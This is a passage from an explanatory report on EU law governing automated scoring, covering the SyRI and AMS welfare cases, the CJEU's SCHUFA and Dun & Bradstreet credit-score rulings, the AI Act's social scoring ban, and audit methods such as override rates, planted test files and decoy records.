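An experiment could separate the two. Suppose an employment service takes 2,000 people with low scores and randomly hides the score from the adviser in half the cases. If advisers approve training for 180 of the 1,000 people whose scores are hidden, but for only 100 of the other 1,000, showing the score has reduced approvals from 18% to 10%. This would be good evidence that the score plays a "sufficiently important role", as the guidelines require when people also contribute to the decision. The Austrian court relied instead on training, instructions and monitoring, which show what the AMS expected of its advisers but not what they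 would have done.

### Who decides whether the treatment is fair

Software can enforce some limits on punishment. It can block officials from stopping a benefit until they have written down a reason, or send every demand above a certain amount to a senior colleague. It can also compare the size of the penalty with the size of the mistake. If a family received €12,000 in childcare benefits and cannot document €400 of its costs, a demand for the full €12,000 is 30 times the undocumented amount. A program can flag every case with a ratio above 5, but a person has to choose that threshold. Even a ratio of 1 may be too harsh if the family cannot pay its rent, while a much higher ratio may be fair in a case of organised fraud.

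That judgement belongs to people who can consider the whole case, and their independence matters. SyRI's advisory group examined proposed projects, but its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The labour inspectorate sat on the group, could take part in projects and made the final selection of suspects. The Hague District Court wanted an independent assessment of the whole project before the data were combined.

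Such a review could also answer the government's argument for secrecy. Some fraudsters will adapt if officials publish every indicator, but the court did not insist on full publication. It found that the law provided no insight into the model and no other safeguards to compensate. An independent body could inspect the indicators, proxy tests and treatment log in confidence, and stop any project that failed the review. People who received a risk report would still need enough information to correct a wrong address or explain an unusual record, such as renting three garages.

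## Credit scores and the SCHUFA judgment

The Dutch tax administration and the Austrian employment service used their own scores, but in consumer credit one company usually computes the score and another decides whether to lend, so each can send a rejected customer to the other for an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv.

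### SCHUFA computes, the bank decides

SCHUFA estimates how likely someone is to meet a payment commitment, such as repaying a loan. It compares the person with people who had similar records in the past and assumes that similar people behave alike. As a simplified example, if 95 of 100 such people repaid their loans, SCHUFA would estimate the person's probability of repaying at about 95%.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman, OQ, whom a lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method. It withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its business customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

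Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA computed the score automatically but denied that it had decided anything. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

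On SCHUFA's reading, OQ could not have obtained a full explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give her one because it had made no decision. The bank might have had to, but banks generally don't know how the agency arrived at a score. The ruling avoids this problem by placing the duty on the agency, which has the information.

The SCHUFA judgment did not outlaw credit scoring. The CJEU described such scores as "prohibited in principle", but the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The German court doubted that its national law met the second exception, because that law regulated the use of scores and not their creation. A new German scoring rule, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026.

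The ruling also left open how customers can prove that a bank relied heavily on a score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic law blog, points out that the CJEU took this reliance from the German court's description. In other cases, customers may have to prove it without access to the bank's files. German courts have disagreed about what proof is enough. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a business that pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless someone proves otherwise (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Nine months later, the higher regional court in Bamberg held that creating or sending a score was not enough (OLG Bamberg, *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts*, 2026).

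On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four SCHUFA cases and made it easier to prove that a score caused a refusal. According to Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, courts presume this if the refusal immediately follows SCHUFA's sending of the score.

### What a rejected customer can find out

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the score it showed her suggested her credit standing was very good.

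An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores for comparison. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held instead that the woman had a right to a plain-language explanation of which of her data the agency had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step would give her an intelligible explanation. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might write, "Without the unpaid bill from March, your score would have been 91% instead of 78%."

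The explanation must also cover the assessment that the operator received. To avoid explaining a score that nobody used, an agency can store the inputs, the model version and the recipient with every score it sends.

Trade secrecy no longer justifies a blanket refusal. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the German federal court applied this rule to SCHUFA. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of someone's credit history, and how it weighed these types against each other.

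SCHUFA nevertheless won its four appeals, and a court in Dresden must now rehear the cases. The federal judges doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA computes only for consumers themselves. Hubrig objects that people can now demand the weights only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. They can still ask for their data at any time, so they can find a debt recorded by mistake before they apply, but they may not discover an unreasonable weight until after a refusal.

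### Why most credit scores fall outside the ban

All these duties come from the GDPR. A credit score can also meet several conditions of point (c), the AI Act's social scoring ban, because it evaluates people on data collected over time and can lead to worse treatment. The European Commission even cites SCHUFA's method as a possible example of such an evaluation. What normally keeps credit, insurance and fraud scores outside the ban is that they use relevant data for a specific, lawful purpose and lead to proportionate treatment. The Commission's examples show how the same kind of score can fall on either side:

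| Score | Normally outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Income, expenses and debts determine a loan decision | Unrelated personal characteristics determine a housing loan |
| Insurance | A device in the car records speeding, and the premium rises in proportion | A life insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank |
| Fraud | A company examines transactions and past history on its own service | A welfare agency uses a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social platforms |

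A score is much easier to justify during an inspection if it complies with a law that lists the permitted data. The Commission refers lenders to the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 and bars them from using social networks as a source for creditworthiness checks.

A credit score that falls outside the ban must still meet other rules. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that AI systems for credit scoring typically count as high-risk under the AI Act, which requires risk management, data governance and human oversight.

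### From a loan score to a landlord's refusal

Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans and requires a score of 600 for a new loan. Elena scores 640 based on her finances. The lender then adds two inputs, her social media activity and her partner's nationality. Her accounts are often active late at night, which lowers her score by 25 points, and her partner's nationality lowers it by another 30, to 585. The lender also sells its scores to landlords, who require 620.

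| Step | Elena's score | Condition of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lender starts using the model | – | An AI system is in use |
| 2. It scores two years of income, spending and repayments | 640, loan approved | Evaluation over time, but with relevant data |
| 3. It adds social media activity | 615, loan still approved | Data from an unrelated context; applicants closer to the cut-off now lose their loans |
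| 4. It adds her partner's nationality | 585, loan refused | More unrelated data, and treatment that is hard to justify |
| 5. It sells the score to landlords | 585, flat refused | Worse treatment in another context, by another company |

The ban probably applies from step 3, even though Elena still gets her loan then, because a score only has to be capable of leading to worse treatment. An applicant with 610 points from her finances would now fall below the cut-off. A lender that checks its inputs only after complaints would therefore check too late. Before releasing the model, it could use the input registers and proxy tests described for welfare agencies.

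Step 5 would be debatable on its own. Unpaid debts are arguably relevant to whether a tenant will pay the rent, so a landlord could defend using a score based only on them. That defence is weaker if the score includes two years of detailed spending, and a company that sold such a score to employers would find it even harder to justify.

The landlord's refusal also illustrates why an honest explanation has to show the effect of changing inputs in combination as well as one at a time. Without the social media data, Elena would have had 610 points, and without her partner's nationality she would have had 615. Both scores are below the 620 she needed, so the lender could truthfully tell her that neither input alone changed the result. Without both inputs, she would have had 640 points and passed.

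### Hiding a score on paper

A company can keep using a score like Elena's while its documents suggest that it has no score, that a person makes the decisions, or that its responsibility ended with the sale.

| What the documents say | What may happen in practice | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The system produces a "segment" or "insight" | Decisions depend on it as they would on a score | Change only the label and compare the decisions |
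| A person makes the final decision | The reviewer nearly always confirms the score | Override rates, review times and planted errors |
| The buyer may use the score only for lending | The buyer uses it for something else or passes it on | Contract limits, logs of each use and decoy records |

Calling a score a label or a ranking makes no legal difference, because the Commission's guidelines count both as scores. An inspector still has to find out whether the label affects the lender's decisions. Suppose a lender refuses 8% of the applicants it labels "settled savers" and 35% of those it labels "flexible movers". That gap could come from differences in income. If the inspector resubmits the same applications with only the label changed and some approvals become refusals, the label works as a score. A supplier could make this test harder by selling ten separate "insights" that the buyer's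 software adds up. The inspector would then have to vary them together in the buyer's system.

A reviewer who only nominally checks decisions is harder to detect. One sign is a low override rate, which is the share of computed results that reviewers change. If reviewers change 12 of 2,000 refusals and spend a median of 20 seconds on files that take five minutes to read, they are probably not reviewing much. But a low rate alone is ambiguous, as with the Austrian employment service, so the lender could also add 50 test files with an obvious error, such as a debt that the attached documents show the applicant has repaid. Reviewers who are doing their job would correct most of these files, say 45. If they correct only three, they are approving whatever the computer produces.

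A required minimum override rate would be a poor control, since reviewers could meet it by changing results at random. A better control would record the reason for each override and check whether reviewers override the score more often when the file contains evidence against it.

There is little published evidence on how often reviewers depart from credit scores. The closest is a court's finding that banks refuse loans "in almost all cases" after a low score, but this describes practice and is not a measured rate. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Staff changed fewer than one in 100 results in Poland's abandoned system for profiling unemployed people, according to official figures. But Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. People can evidently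 catch errors if they have other information and enough freedom to act on it.

Under the GDPR, a customer could lose the right to an explanation from the credit agency if the bank's staff weigh the whole file, because the bank may then no longer "draw strongly" on the score. A reviewer who merely confirms the score does not change the agency's legal position. The AI Act's ban, however, can still apply when a person makes the final decision.

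Resale requires controls at both the seller and the buyer. The seller's contract can limit the score to one purpose, prohibit further resale, set a deletion date and allow audits. Its software can support those terms by answering one query at a time instead of delivering a file of scores, and by recording the buyer, purpose and time of each query. The buyer needs a matching log of its decisions, because the seller does not know what happened after the query. An AI company whose model computes the scores usually knows even less. Timestamps in the two logs would also help show whether the German presumption holds. A refusal four seconds after the score arrived would support it, while a dated note from a reviewer who examined payslips might rebut it.

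The seller can also include decoys, which are records of invented people, and give each bank different ones. If a decoy's score turns up in a landlord's database, the seller knows which bank passed on the data. Decoys can expose careless copying of whole files, but not a bank employee who tells a landlord one tenant's score. Many landlords in Germany also ask applicants to bring their own credit report. None of these controls prevents that, and only a rule addressed to landlords can limit it.

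### Where the line should lie

SCHUFA argued in the OQ case that it only supplies information and that its customers make the decisions. The German federal court noted that SCHUFA's business protects lenders from losses. Lenders have an interest in using any data that improve the prediction, and Germany's earlier scoring law largely followed this logic. It required the data to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method, though it prohibited scores based only on addresses.

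Consumer advocates want credit scores to use data with a recognisable connection to payment. SCHUFA has been introducing a new score with twelve published criteria since spring 2026, and the consumer federation vzbv collected complaints about it from March to May. People reported losing points after moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated his short credit history as a risk, and a man with over €300,000 in liquid savings and no debts also felt unfairly rated. vzbv chose particularly striking cases, so they do not show how common such problems are.

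Both positions have a weakness. Suppose 4% of people who often switch providers default, compared with 3% of everyone else. A lender with a million such switchers can expect 10,000 extra defaults, so the difference is worth knowing. But 96% of the switchers would have repaid, and the lender would penalise them for sensible behaviour. That objection is not decisive on its own, because most people who miss one payment also repay their next loan, and few would want lenders to ignore missed payments.

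The Commission's test is closer to the consumer federation's position, since it depends on whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose and whether people could reasonably expect this use. A partner's nationality fails that test even if it improves the prediction. The length of someone's credit history probably passes, although it puts young people at a disadvantage. This seems the better test, because a purely statistical one would allow almost anything that correlates with default in a large enough dataset.

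Data protection authorities have not always sided with consumers. In 2020 the commissioner in the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint because it was not established that SCHUFA had broken the German scoring rules. But a year later, the EU's two data protection bodies welcomed the plan to ban social scoring and warned that such scoring can lead to discrimination, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

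The new § 37a sets requirements for transparency and for the data that scores may use. vzbv still asks how the law will prevent unfair treatment based on traits unrelated to payment, and what happens to people in unusual circumstances. It also asks whether the rule reliably covers every external credit score. If it does not, a company could avoid the rule by changing what it sells, for instance by offering landlords a "tenant insight" instead of a credit score.
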